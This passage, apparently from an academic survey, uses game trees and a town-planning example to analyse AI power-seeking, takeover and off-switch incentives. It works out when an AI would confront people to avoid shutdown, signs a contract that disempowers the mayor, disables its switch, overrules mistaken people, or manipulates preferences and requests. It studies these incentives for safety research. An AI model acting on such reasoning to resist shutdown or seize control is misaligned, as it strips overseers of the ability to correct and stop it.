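These biases can conflict. In a discussion of an earlier draft of the paper, Gallow said that a power-seeking move allows more follow-ups, so more plans begin with one, which makes it more likely to belong to the best plan. But those plans are also less predictable, which counts against them. He said he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular decision.

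Gallow also doubts that disempowering people keeps an AI's options open, since it leaves the AI with fewer agents to interact with. In the town, for example, signing the data centre contract settles the matter for everybody, including the AI. The AI signs because it gets 10 from a data centre, and a preference for keeping its options open would be a reason not to sign.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usefulness of power to an AI doesn't mean the AI will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophic takeover, one has to show that the AI would care so little about harming people that it would consider the power worth the harm. A theorem about rearranged rewards can't show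 this, because it doesn't establish what the AI's goals are.

In one example, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting one sheep or another. The agent can enter Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers have a very easy safety measure, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep are much alike and treat Dreamland as it treats being off. Thorstad leans towards the second answer, which also undermines the original argument that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because that argument relied on the number of states too.

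The random-payoff calculation has the same weakness. Splitting the data centre into ten possible designs raises the number of outcomes from 4 to 13, and the chance that the AI wants to keep control from 75% to 92%, although nothing about the AI has changed. An AI that wants computing power would value the ten designs almost equally, so drawing their payoffs independently would misrepresent its preferences.

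We can still make a more modest claim that doesn't depend on counting: an AI that wants something it can get only by acting will usually do worse once people turn it off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a similar middle position. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the idea may have limited value for prediction, partly because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

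Turner's view of the theorems has changed. In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) extended them from perfect optimisers to a wide range of decision procedures. He concluded that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most possible goals conflict with people's. But Turner and colleagues added a warning to the original paper, after the NeurIPS machine-learning conference accepted it in 2021, that optimal policies "can be qualitatively divorced from real-world learned policies".

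Turner came to think the early work had confused reward with a goal. During training, a reward adjusts how a system behaves, but the system need not end up wanting the reward or anything like it. He also calls it unrealistic to assume that developers who might specify one goal might equally specify any reshuffled version of it. He still likes the mathematics and thinks the later, broader theorems might apply to realistic systems.

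It is safer to solve the tree for each of several goals that training might plausibly have produced, and report which goals lead to a takeover. Tests on real systems can then help narrow the list of goals.

### When would it pay to confront people?

The power-seeking theorems compare shutting down with staying on but leave out what the AI might lose by staying on. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) includes this loss. In its model, the AI earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs. If it cooperates, people shut it down with probability *p* at each step, after which it earns nothing. If it confronts them, it takes a one-off penalty *C*, earns no reward in that step, and then runs undisturbed for ever. The discount factor γ again measures the AI's patience.

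Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)), because the AI must survive each step to earn the next reward. Confronting is worth γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. It therefore pays whenever *C* is below this threshold:

*C*\* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))

For a patient AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, running undisturbed is worth 0.99/0.01 = 99, while cooperating is worth 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50.25. The AI confronts people if the penalty for doing so is less than 48.75, the reward from nearly 49 steps of work. An impatient AI with γ = 0.5 wouldn't confront anyone even if there were no penalty and it faced a 50% chance of shutdown at each step, because it would lose the current step's reward and cares little about later ones.

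Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, but his formula is easy to extend to attempts that can fail. Suppose an attempt works with probability *q*, lowers the AI's payoff by 1 either way, and leads to immediate shutdown if it fails. In the case just described, confronting is then worth 99*q* − 1, so the AI needs a success rate of about 52% before it will try. The planning AI in the town needed only a one-in-eight chance. The difference comes from what each AI gets by behaving well, which is about half of its best possible result here and 3 out of 10 in the town.

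The threshold also depends on how readily people use the off switch. If the chance of shutdown falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, *C*\* falls from 48.75 to about 8, so the AI has less reason to fight over the switch when people use it less often. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the switch for safety, because promising never to use it would remove the AI's motive for a confrontation but also give up the control that the switch provides.

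Saklakov then lets people choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would gain by fighting people who trust it, they should expect this and shut it down first, so there is no peaceful equilibrium. If it would lose by fighting, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium, provided that people know its incentives. Saklakov also rules out a peaceful equilibrium when the AI is indifferent between fighting and cooperating, but this doesn't follow from the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium, since such an AI would gain nothing by switching from cooperation to fighting.

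Saklakov claims more in words than his formula supports. He says that for "almost all" reward functions a misaligned AI would remove the threat of shutdown, and he credits this to Turner and colleagues, but their result is about most rearrangements of a reward function. His table contains several misaligned AIs that would rather cooperate, because fighting carries too large a penalty or they give too little weight to the future. His theorem that an aligned AI never confronts people is true by construction, because he represents alignment as an enormous *C*. The paper is a single-author preprint posted in January 2026, with no sign of peer review. The algebra behind the threshold is simple enough to check by hand and is correct, but it doesn't establish that any real AI has a γ, a *p* and a *C* in this sense.

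### Making cooperation pay

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from a similarly gloomy game in *AI Rights for Human Safety* and ask how to change it. People and a misaligned AI each decide at the same moment whether to attack the other or leave it alone. The AI is powerful enough to be a threat but not so powerful that people would have no chance. In each cell of the table, people's payoff comes first:

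| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0, and if it doesn't, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

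Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights to hold property and make contracts. An AI that can earn and keep things through trade has more to lose from a war, and so do its trading partners. Suppose that trade raises the value of peace to 6,000 for each side and changes nothing else. Attacking a peaceful neighbour still brings 5,000, which is less than the 6,000 from staying at peace, so mutual peace becomes an equilibrium.

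War also remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. With these numbers, each side prefers peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to choose peace. Raising the value of peace to 9,000 lowers that figure to 20%. Larger gains from trade therefore make peace less fragile, but each side still needs some confidence that the other will choose it.

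Trade also has to make peace worth more than victory before anyone attacks. A firm that cheats a customer may lose later sales, but in this game a successful attack disempowers the other side for good, so the victim cannot retaliate. The proposal therefore works best while the AI needs things that only people can provide. If the AI could one day run the power stations and chip factories itself, it would lose less by doing without people, and the value of peace might fall from 6,000 back below 5,000.

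The town example shows why a promise from the AI isn't enough. Suppose the mayor has the hospital goal and the AI can sign contracts again. With the AI off, she builds a school, which gives her 5 and the AI 2. If the AI promised to win the hospital money and kept its word, she would get 10 and it would get 3, so both would gain. But once it is on, it can get 10 instead of 3 by signing for the data centre. The mayor foresees this and leaves it off. The promise fails for the same reason as the incumbent's threat to fight in Osborne's entry game, which is that whoever made it would not want to carry it out when the time came.

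Both would therefore benefit from constraining the AI. Removing its access to contracts would be enough. A penalty would also work if it reduced what a takeover is worth to the AI from 10 to below 3. If the town imposed the penalty only half the time, it would have to be twice as large. The town must also still be able to penalise the AI after it has signed. An AI might also bind itself by changing its own code, though that reassures the mayor only if she can check the change and the AI can't reverse it.

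People's promises have the same problem. The mayor could offer the AI computing time worth 8 to it in return for winning money for the hospital. The AI would then get 11 by cooperating, more than the 10 it would get from a takeover. But once the hospital has its money, the mayor gains nothing by handing over the computing time. An AI that solves the tree will expect her to refuse and will sign the data centre contract first. Salib and Goldstein's proposal helps most here, because a right to enforce contracts in court could make her offer credible. But people also write the laws and appoint the judges, so the AI would have to believe that they won't abolish its rights as soon as it has done the work.

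### Where people depart from the method

All these predictions rely on backward induction or on players who reason equally well about each other. The centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, is the standard case where that reasoning looks wrong. Two players take turns to stop the game or continue, and the total payoff grows as play goes on. Here is a version with four decision points:

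| If play stops at | Who decides | Person gets | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | person | 2 | 0 |
| Point 2 | AI | 1 | 3 |
| Point 3 | person | 4 | 2 |
| Point 4 | AI | 3 | 5 |
| Nobody stops | | 6 | 4 |

At point 4, the AI would stop, because it gets 5 by stopping and 4 by continuing. The person expects this, so they would stop at point 3 to get 4 instead of 3. The AI would therefore stop at point 2, and so the person stops at point 1. The person gets 2 and the AI gets 0, but if both had kept continuing, the person would have got 6 and the AI 4.

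People seldom play this way. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, summarises three decades of experiments, starting with work by the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in 1992. In games where the total payoff grows, the great majority of people don't stop at their first opportunity, and they stop later when the game is longer. When the total stays the same, so one player's gain is the other's loss, they mostly stop at once.

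An AI that expects people to play as they ordinarily do also has good reason to continue. At point 2 it can stop and get 3 for certain, or continue and get 5 if the person also continues and 2 if the person stops. Continuing is better if it thinks the person will continue more than a third of the time. So a selfish AI may cooperate for a while because it predicts people accurately, but it will still stop at point 4, which makes early cooperation weak evidence of how the AI will behave at the end.

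The town tree is less vulnerable to this problem. The modeller can predict a takeover by assuming only that the AI prefers a payoff of 10 to one of 3, without a long chain of guesses about what each side expects of the other. In longer trees, it is better to replace the perfectly rational person with a realistic model of how people behave, as Heitzig and Potham do, and then solve for the AI's moves against that model.

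Ismail used the centipede game for a bolder purpose, which was to prove that a superhuman general AI can't exist under certain conditions. By his definition, such an AI must outperform a person in at least one game, never do worse than a person in any game, and never play in a way that experts on the game would judge below average. To outperform someone is to earn a higher expected payoff over repeated games in which the two swap roles. His proof rests on three assumptions:

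- **Access:** the person can read and copy the AI's source code, and so knows its policy throughout the game.
- **Rationality:** the person then chooses the best reply to that policy.
- **Freedom of the mind:** the AI can't copy the person's brain or otherwise predict what the person will do.

Ismail applies these to a long centipede game, in which the AI fails the definition however often it continues. An AI that nearly always stops at once earns far less than ordinary players do, so experts would judge its play below average. If it continues often enough to avoid that judgment, a person who has read its policy can stop just before it does. In the four-point game, for example, when the AI plans to stop at point 4, the person stops at point 3 and gets 4, while the AI gets 2.

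Ismail acknowledges that the conclusion no longer follows if any of the three assumptions fails. Without access, the person has to guess the AI's policy and may guess wrong. A person who isn't rational may read the policy and still respond badly. If the AI can predict the person, each side tries to outguess the other, and the one with more computing power may win. Ismail therefore recommends wide access to AI research and strict rules on digital copies of human brains.

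At least two of the assumptions look doubtful for modern systems. The code of a trained AI consists mostly of a vast set of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal its policy the way reading a short program might. A person could copy the system and run it many times to sample its behaviour. An AI also doesn't need a copy of someone's brain to predict them fairly well, since it can learn from records of how other people behave.

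The definition of superhuman is also unusual, because an AI that beat people at every other game would not meet it if a careful reader of its code could beat it at this one. The theorem therefore gives the town little protection. With full access to the planning AI's policy, the mayor would know to leave it off, which is valuable. But if she had already switched it on, she would only know in advance that it was about to sign the contract.

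## Predicting the moves of an AI that is unsure what people want

An AI with the computing goal signs for a data centre regardless of what the mayor thinks. The town might do better with an AI whose only goal is to get the mayor what she wants. Such an AI doesn't know at first what she wants, so it has to choose between acting on its best guess and letting her decide.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this choice to a game between one robot and one person. The robot has a plan and moves first. It can carry out the plan at once, which bypasses its off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also announce the plan and wait, and the person then either allows the plan or switches the robot off. In the town, say the AI has drafted a contract for a charity to build and run a hospital on the plot:

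```
AI --- sign ------------------------------- U
   |-- switch itself off ------------------ 0
   |-- wait ------- mayor --- allow ------- U
                      |------ stop -------- 0
```

*U* is what the contract is worth to the mayor, on a new scale where an empty plot is worth 0. Both players get the payoff at the leaf, but only the mayor knows *U*. It is 10 if she trusts the charity and −20 if she doesn't. The AI assigns an 80% probability to her trusting the charity.

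### Why waiting pays

Signing at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI waits and the mayor never makes mistakes, she allows the contract when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −20. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average, which is 4 more than the AI's next-best move.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this difference the AI's incentive to let people switch it off, and write it as Δ. If π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows a plan of value *U*, then:

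Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

E stands for an average over the AI's beliefs about *U*. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better.

By their first theorem, if a person allows a plan exactly when *U* is at least 0, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the plan might help and might also do harm. In the contract example, waiting is better than signing by an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4, because it avoids the losses from bad contracts. It is better than switching off by an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because it keeps the gains from good contracts. Δ is the smaller of these two numbers, 4.

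The result holds even if the AI is confident. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can book an expensive hotel for its user. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure she would approve. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The assistant should still ask, but it gains only 0.5.

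Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a result about the value of information, a version of which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. A decision-maker who looks at free evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who doesn't. The mayor's decision is evidence of this kind, because it shows whether *U* is positive or negative.

The AI's incentive to wait disappears if the off switch works at random. If a power cut stopped the AI half the time, regardless of the contract's value, waiting would be worth only 2, compared with 4 for signing at once. Likewise, an AI that treats the mayor as just another part of its surroundings has a reason to wait only if it expects her to stop bad contracts more often than good ones.

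### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the mayor makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the contract is good or bad. She now allows a good contract with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is worth:

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*

Subtracting the 4 from signing gives Δ = 4 − 12*e*, which reaches zero when *e* is one third.

| Chance of a mistake | Value of waiting | Value of signing | Incentive to wait |
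|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| One third | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | −2 |

If the mayor is wrong more than a third of the time, an AI whose only goal is to do what is best for her will sign the contract before she can stop it. This is sometimes the right design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

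Waiting can also leave a particular mayor worse off than if nobody had switched the AI on, even though it is the best of the AI's three moves on average. At a 10% error rate, a mayor who distrusts the charity lets the contract through one time in ten, so her expected payoff is −2 when the AI waits and 0 without the AI. The AI therefore fails the strict non-obstruction test for her goal.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with the formula π(*U*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. With β = 10, the mayor allows a contract worth 10 about 73% of the time and one worth −20 about 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, so Δ is about 1.4.

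Their second theorem gives Δ when the AI's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

π′ is the slope of π, so its average measures how strongly the person responds to the plan's value. A correction is a decision that overrules the AI's best guess, such as stopping a plan that looks good on average. The first term is what the AI gains because corrections depend on the plan's value, and the second is what it would lose if they came at random. The proof uses the fact that, for a normal distribution, the average of *U* × π(*U*) equals μ times the average of π plus σ² times the average slope. When μ is positive, subtracting μ, the value of acting, gives the formula.

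The hospital contract's value has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12, so a normal belief with the same mean and standard deviation is a natural one to try first, followed by a more confident one. The last column is for a mayor whose errors in judging the contract's value are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 16.

| AI's belief about *U* | Δ with a faultless mayor | Δ with a mayor who misjudges |
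|---|---|---|
| Mean 4, standard deviation 12 | 3.05 | 1.13 |
| Mean 4, standard deviation 4 | 0.33 | −1.24 |

Both AIs would wait for a faultless mayor. But the more confident AI wouldn't wait for the mayor who misjudges, because it expects her to block too many good contracts.

Normally distributed beliefs are often unrealistic, and Wängberg and colleagues replaced them with a formula that needs only five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case. (The loss term in their printed theorem uses the chance of a correct decision instead of the chance of a mistake, but the proof uses the correct probability.) If the mayor wrongly stops a good contract with probability *f* and wrongly allows a bad one with probability *g*, then Δ = 4 − 8*f* − 4*g*.

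The mayor's two kinds of mistake, blocking good contracts and allowing bad ones, affect the AI's incentive to wait differently. A cautious mayor who blocks every bad contract but also half the good ones gives it no incentive to wait. A careless mayor who allows every good contract and 90% of the bad ones gives it an incentive of 0.4. The AI may therefore readily wait for approval from somebody who approves nearly everything.

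Wängberg and colleagues' formula works only if the mayor's error rate doesn't depend on how good or bad the contract is, so they go too far in claiming that their five numbers determine the AI's choice for any pattern of human error. Suppose that half of the good contracts are worth 1 and half are worth 19, and the mayor wrongly stops 20% of good contracts overall. If her mistakes are spread evenly, she loses an average of 2 per good contract. If she makes them only on contracts worth 1, the average loss is 0.2, yet the five numbers are the same.

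### The price of extra uncertainty

Uncertainty gives the AI a reason to wait, but too much can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers. The robot gets a noisy signal of what each customer wants, and the designer can make it rely on that signal less than it should. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty was exactly what the evidence justified.

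An AI needs some idea of what the mayor wants in order to suggest anything worth allowing. Suppose it can propose either a hospital contract or a school contract, and exactly one suits her. The right contract is worth 10 and the wrong one −20. A survey points to the hospital and is right 80% of the time. An AI that follows the survey proposes the hospital, which is worth 8 on average if the mayor never errs, because she blocks the contract when it is wrong. If the designers make the AI ignore the survey, it picks a contract at random and is right half the time, so the average falls to 5.

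The AI that ignores the survey estimates that it would get −5 from signing at once, so its next-best move is to switch off. Its incentive to wait is 5, up from 4, but the town has lost 3 in value in exchange. With five possible contracts and one right answer, a random proposal would be worth only 2. In the simulations, too, a given incentive to wait required a larger loss of value when the robot had more options.

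Asking can also carry a penalty, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* notes that the main results require human feedback to have none. If each question takes up time worth 1 to the mayor, the incentive drops from 4 − 12*e* to 3 − 12*e*. In the hotel example, the assistant books without asking if the penalty is more than 0.5.

### When the AI's assumptions are wrong

The theorems assume that the AI's beliefs about the person are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when those beliefs are wrong. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which an AI tries to maximise a person's payoffs while learning what those payoffs are.

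In Carey's example, the AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which it is and advises the AI. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the AI treats the risky action as worth either 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the person advises. There is therefore a 5% chance that the AI is faulty and the risky action is worth −50. This produces an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person could gain from the game even if everything else went perfectly.

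Adding an off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it. The faulty AI is uncertain which of two values is right, but both favour carrying on. It can't learn that the error is in its list of possible values. The same would happen in the town if a programmer entered the −20 as +20. The AI would then think the contract was good for every mayor. If the mayor told it to stop, it would assume she had made a mistake.

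Carey then tried several repairs. Programming the AI to obey every shutdown order gives the person an average of 0.9, but only if the AI can't avoid the situations where the switch works. If it can, the faulty AI avoids them. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound AI shut itself down, so it produces nothing. Making the reward exactly equal to what the AI would have got by carrying on works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the AI's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises that reward, for example because the AI can reuse the switch's parts.

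Testing the AI before trusting it can fail as well. Under one proposal, the AI obeys every suggestion for a while, then acts independently only if it has learned to predict those suggestions accurately. Suppose the planning AI's software records "lease the plot" and "sell the plot" under the same code. The mayor chooses to lease every time, and the AI passes the test by predicting the code perfectly, but it sells the plot once it acts independently.

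Carey's main point is that an off switch shouldn't depend on the rest of the system working correctly, because people need the switch most when the rest has gone wrong. He recommends a small module that watches for shutdown orders and can override everything else, with code simple enough for people to verify. The AI must also have no reason to remove or bypass that module. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, though he didn't build one. Carey and Everitt later treated obedience and human vigilance as formal conditions in their own right.

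### An AI that has finished learning

Even a correct AI loses its reason to wait as it learns. If the AI thinks the mayor trusts the charity with probability *p*, and signing is better than switching off, it will wait only while her error rate is below 20(1 − *p*)/(20 − 10*p*).

| AI's confidence that the contract is good | Highest error rate at which it still waits |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 18% |
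| 99% | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% |

An AI that is completely certain what people want gains nothing by waiting for anybody. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such an AI may still wait for a faultless person, because it expects her to make the same choice, but it will overrule anyone who might make a mistake. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference, because an AI that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them.

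If the AI is right, overruling a mistaken mayor gives her what she wants. Overruling her is dangerous when the AI is confident but wrong. Suppose it is 99% sure that she trusts the charity, the true probability is 80%, and she makes mistakes 5% of the time. Waiting is actually worth 7.4 and signing 4, but the AI calculates that signing is better. The mayor wants the switch because she can't easily tell whether the AI's confidence is justified.

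Even if an AI knows the mayor's goal exactly, it still has a reason to wait as long as she is likely to know something useful that it doesn't. For instance, she may have heard that the charity is about to go bankrupt. *U* depends on such facts as well as on her tastes.

But the mayor may not be the AI's only source of that information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. If the mayor makes mistakes 10% of the time, waiting for her is worth 6.8. If the AI can instead study town records that predict her true wishes with a 5% error rate, acting on them is worth 8 − 12 × 0.05 = 7.4. An AI that can't do both will choose the records over the mayor. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the incentive to wait depends both on well-calibrated uncertainty and on where else the AI can get the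 same information.

Learning can also stop too early. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that watching even a perfectly rational person may leave an AI unsure of her goal, because the same action can be best for several goals. For example, an AI may think a mayor is equally likely to want a park or a school. If clearing the plot is the only good first step towards a park but one of two equally good first steps towards a school, seeing her clear it raises the probability of a park from one half to only two thirds. The AI still has a reason to ask, but if it acts on its best guess without asking, it will build the wrong thing a third of the time.

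### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything she needs to decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives each side private information and finds that an AI may be right to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational. In its main example, an AI has written code to delete some files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code suits the old version or the new. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for the old version is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while code for the new version is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0.

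If the AI always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. She allows the code only on version 2.0, where the average payoff is 2, so the plan is worth 1. The pair do better if the AI runs old code at once and asks only about new code. When it asks, she knows the code is new, so she stops it on version 1.0. This plan is worth 1.75.

It seems natural to expect that giving the person more information would make the AI ask more often. A variation of the example shows that it can do the opposite. There are now three equally likely versions, and the AI's code is equally likely to be type A or type B:

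| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version, the AI does best by always asking. She stops the code on both kinds of version 1 and allows it on 2.0, for an average payoff of one third of 3, or 1. Running code A without asking would lower the average to 5/6.

If she sees the full version number, always asking is worth 7/6. The AI does better by running code A at once, for an average of 2/3, and asking only about code B. She then knows that a question means code B, so she stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on the other two, for an average of 2. Since the two types of code are equally likely, this plan is worth 4/3. Her extra knowledge makes her answers about code B more valuable, and the AI makes the best use of them by asking only when it has code B. It therefore asks half as often as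 before.

Communication can have the same effect. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* lets both sides send a message before they act, with no direct effect on the payoffs, and proves that giving the AI more possible messages, or the person fewer, can make the AI wait less often. However, if the AI can tell the person everything it has seen, there is always a best plan in which it waits every time, and if she can tell the AI everything she has seen, there is always a best plan in which it never waits.

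More information or communication never lowers the payoff of the best joint plan. But a joint plan assumes the person knows how the AI uses its questions. If she ignores what a question implies, giving her more information can sometimes lower the payoff, so an AI trying to raise the payoff may have a reason to keep her less informed.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how missing the meaning of a question can cause an accident. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The plan is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if its bracket is failing. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing, but the operator can't see this and knows only that there is a 30% chance of it. Her expected value for the plan is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve it.

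Asking reduces the payoff by 100. The robot expects the operator to approve, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls. If both understood a question as a warning, she would stop the robot whenever it asked. The robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that she is the type of operator who would lose 840, so it estimates that this arrangement is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more than never asking. The robot and the operator have the same goal and the off switch works, but the accident still happens because they haven't agreed on what a question means. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to repeated oversight and includes the off-switch game as a special case.

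### Learning from stated preferences

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, use a cooking example to show how an AI could learn a person's tastes before it acts. The person sends the AI a message comparing risottos with different amounts of butter, and from this the AI estimates how much she would like any amount. It then serves a new recipe, keeps her old favourite or lets her choose.

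As in the original game, an AI that is uncertain about a rational person's preferences always does best to let her choose. If she makes random mistakes, letting her choose can be best only if the AI is uncertain, and even then it may not be. If asking her a question lowers the payoff at all, an AI with no uncertainty never asks, even if she makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that a person gains nothing by lying about her preferences, because the AI uses them to help her. They make an exception for a person who makes random errors, since a misleading message could help her in a single round.

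Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the AI learned from 30 noisy comparisons. Three methods estimated the range of tastes that fitted the comparisons, and a fourth used only the single best-fitting estimate. The fourth never let the person choose, while the other three made broadly similar decisions. They conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty, such as ordinary neural networks.

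The simulations confirm the algebra but don't test a deployed AI. An AI that treats its estimate as certain can't gain by consulting someone who makes mistakes, so an AI using the fourth method could never have chosen to ask. Developers can also train neural networks to estimate their own uncertainty, so the result counts more against relying on a single estimate than against neural networks.

Benavoli and colleagues interpret any decision by the AI not to ask the person as disabling the off switch. The two are equivalent in the game tree because both leave the person without a move. But an assistant that serves a new risotto without asking is much less worrying in practice than one that disables its off switch.

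### Does the AI have to value learning?

Neth questions the theorems' assumption that an AI maximises its average payoff. Designers might prefer an AI that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that works with ranges of probabilities where evidence is scarce. Both kinds sometimes turn down free information, so neither can be relied on to ask people what they want. A referee suggested not building such AIs if they are dangerous. Neth replied that many people care about risk and ambiguity themselves and may want their AI to do the same, so they would lose something if such AIs were not built.

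How much this matters depends on which option is safe. An extreme case is an AI that looks only at the worst possible result. If the mayor might allow a bad contract by mistake, waiting could lead to −20, so the AI switches itself off, which loses the hospital but does no other harm. But if the AI is halfway through draining the plot and stopping would flood the neighbours, the same caution would lead it to finish without giving the mayor a chance to stop it.

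Good's theorem also assumes that the decision-maker is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly on new evidence. Neth argues that a sensible AI would have some doubt about this, since exact updating can take far too much computation and any physical system can malfunction. Even a small doubt makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

This objection seems weaker for the basic off-switch game than for learning in general. When the AI waits, the mayor's decision takes effect directly, so the AI can benefit from it without updating on it correctly. The objection matters more if the AI hears her answer and then decides what to do itself. The simulations by Benavoli and colleagues are also mildly reassuring, since approximate updating led to much the same decisions as the more accurate method.

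Neth's other main objection is that the AI may not learn what the person actually prefers. For example, a noisy microphone might turn "no" into "yes". In the hotel example, if the assistant mishears a proportion *m* of answers, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*m* and booking at once is worth 40, so the assistant stops asking once it expects to mishear more than about 1.2% of answers. In the town example, the AI is less confident and has more to lose, so it would still wait even if it misheard 10% of a faultless mayor's answers.

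Good's theorem also assumes that gathering evidence doesn't change the payoffs, but an AI's proposal can change what people want. Neth sets this complication aside while noting that an AI might have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. An AI that persuaded the mayor to trust the charity would get 10 with no risk of −20, even though she could press the off switch at any time.

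Because of these difficulties, some researchers have looked for a reason to obey that doesn't depend on uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* describes Thornley's proposal for an AI that has no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. In their later paper on incomplete preferences, Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction strict priority over the task, so no gain on the task can make up for evading shutdown. Under that rule, the planning AI would stop when told to, even if it were certain that the mayor was wrong.

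However, strict priority is hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. If no amount of progress on the hospital can outweigh even a tiny increase in the risk of failing to shut down, the AI could spend all its time checking the switch. Designers could avoid this by having the AI ignore risks below a small threshold, but they would then have to decide how much risk of disobedience to accept.

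## Checking that a shutdown request returns control

An AI can obey every order to stop and still keep control of people, by influencing the orders they give or by making its own shutdown too harmful to ask for. Carey and Everitt worked out what else has to hold before a shutdown request really returns control. Their shutdown problem has five steps:

1. The AI makes a first decision.
2. The person asks for shutdown or doesn't.
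3. The AI makes a second decision, such as whether to comply.
4. The AI shuts down or keeps running.
5. The person receives a payoff.

Complying and shutting down are separate steps because an AI that agrees to stop may already have started a copy that won't. Shutdown counts only if every agent the AI created also stops. The model also covers longer interactions by counting everything the AI did before the latest request as its first decision.

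The running example is a very capable chatbot, trained to keep people talking to it. Half of its users value the conversation and half would rather stop. If the chatbot keeps running, users who value the conversation get 1 and those who would rather stop get −1. If it shuts down, both get 0. Users ask for shutdown exactly when they would rather stop, unless the chatbot manipulates them, in which case they ask for the opposite of what they want.

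```
manipulate? --> request --> comply? --> shutdown? --> payoff
                   ^                                    ^
                   |                                    |
                   '-------- user's hidden taste -------'
```

### From causal diagram to game tree

The drawing above is a causal diagram, with one entry for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. A game tree of the same problem would start with a chance move for the user's taste, followed by the chatbot's two decisions, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 leaves. An arrow into one of the chatbot's decisions shows what the chatbot can observe when it makes that decision, which an information set would show in the game tree.

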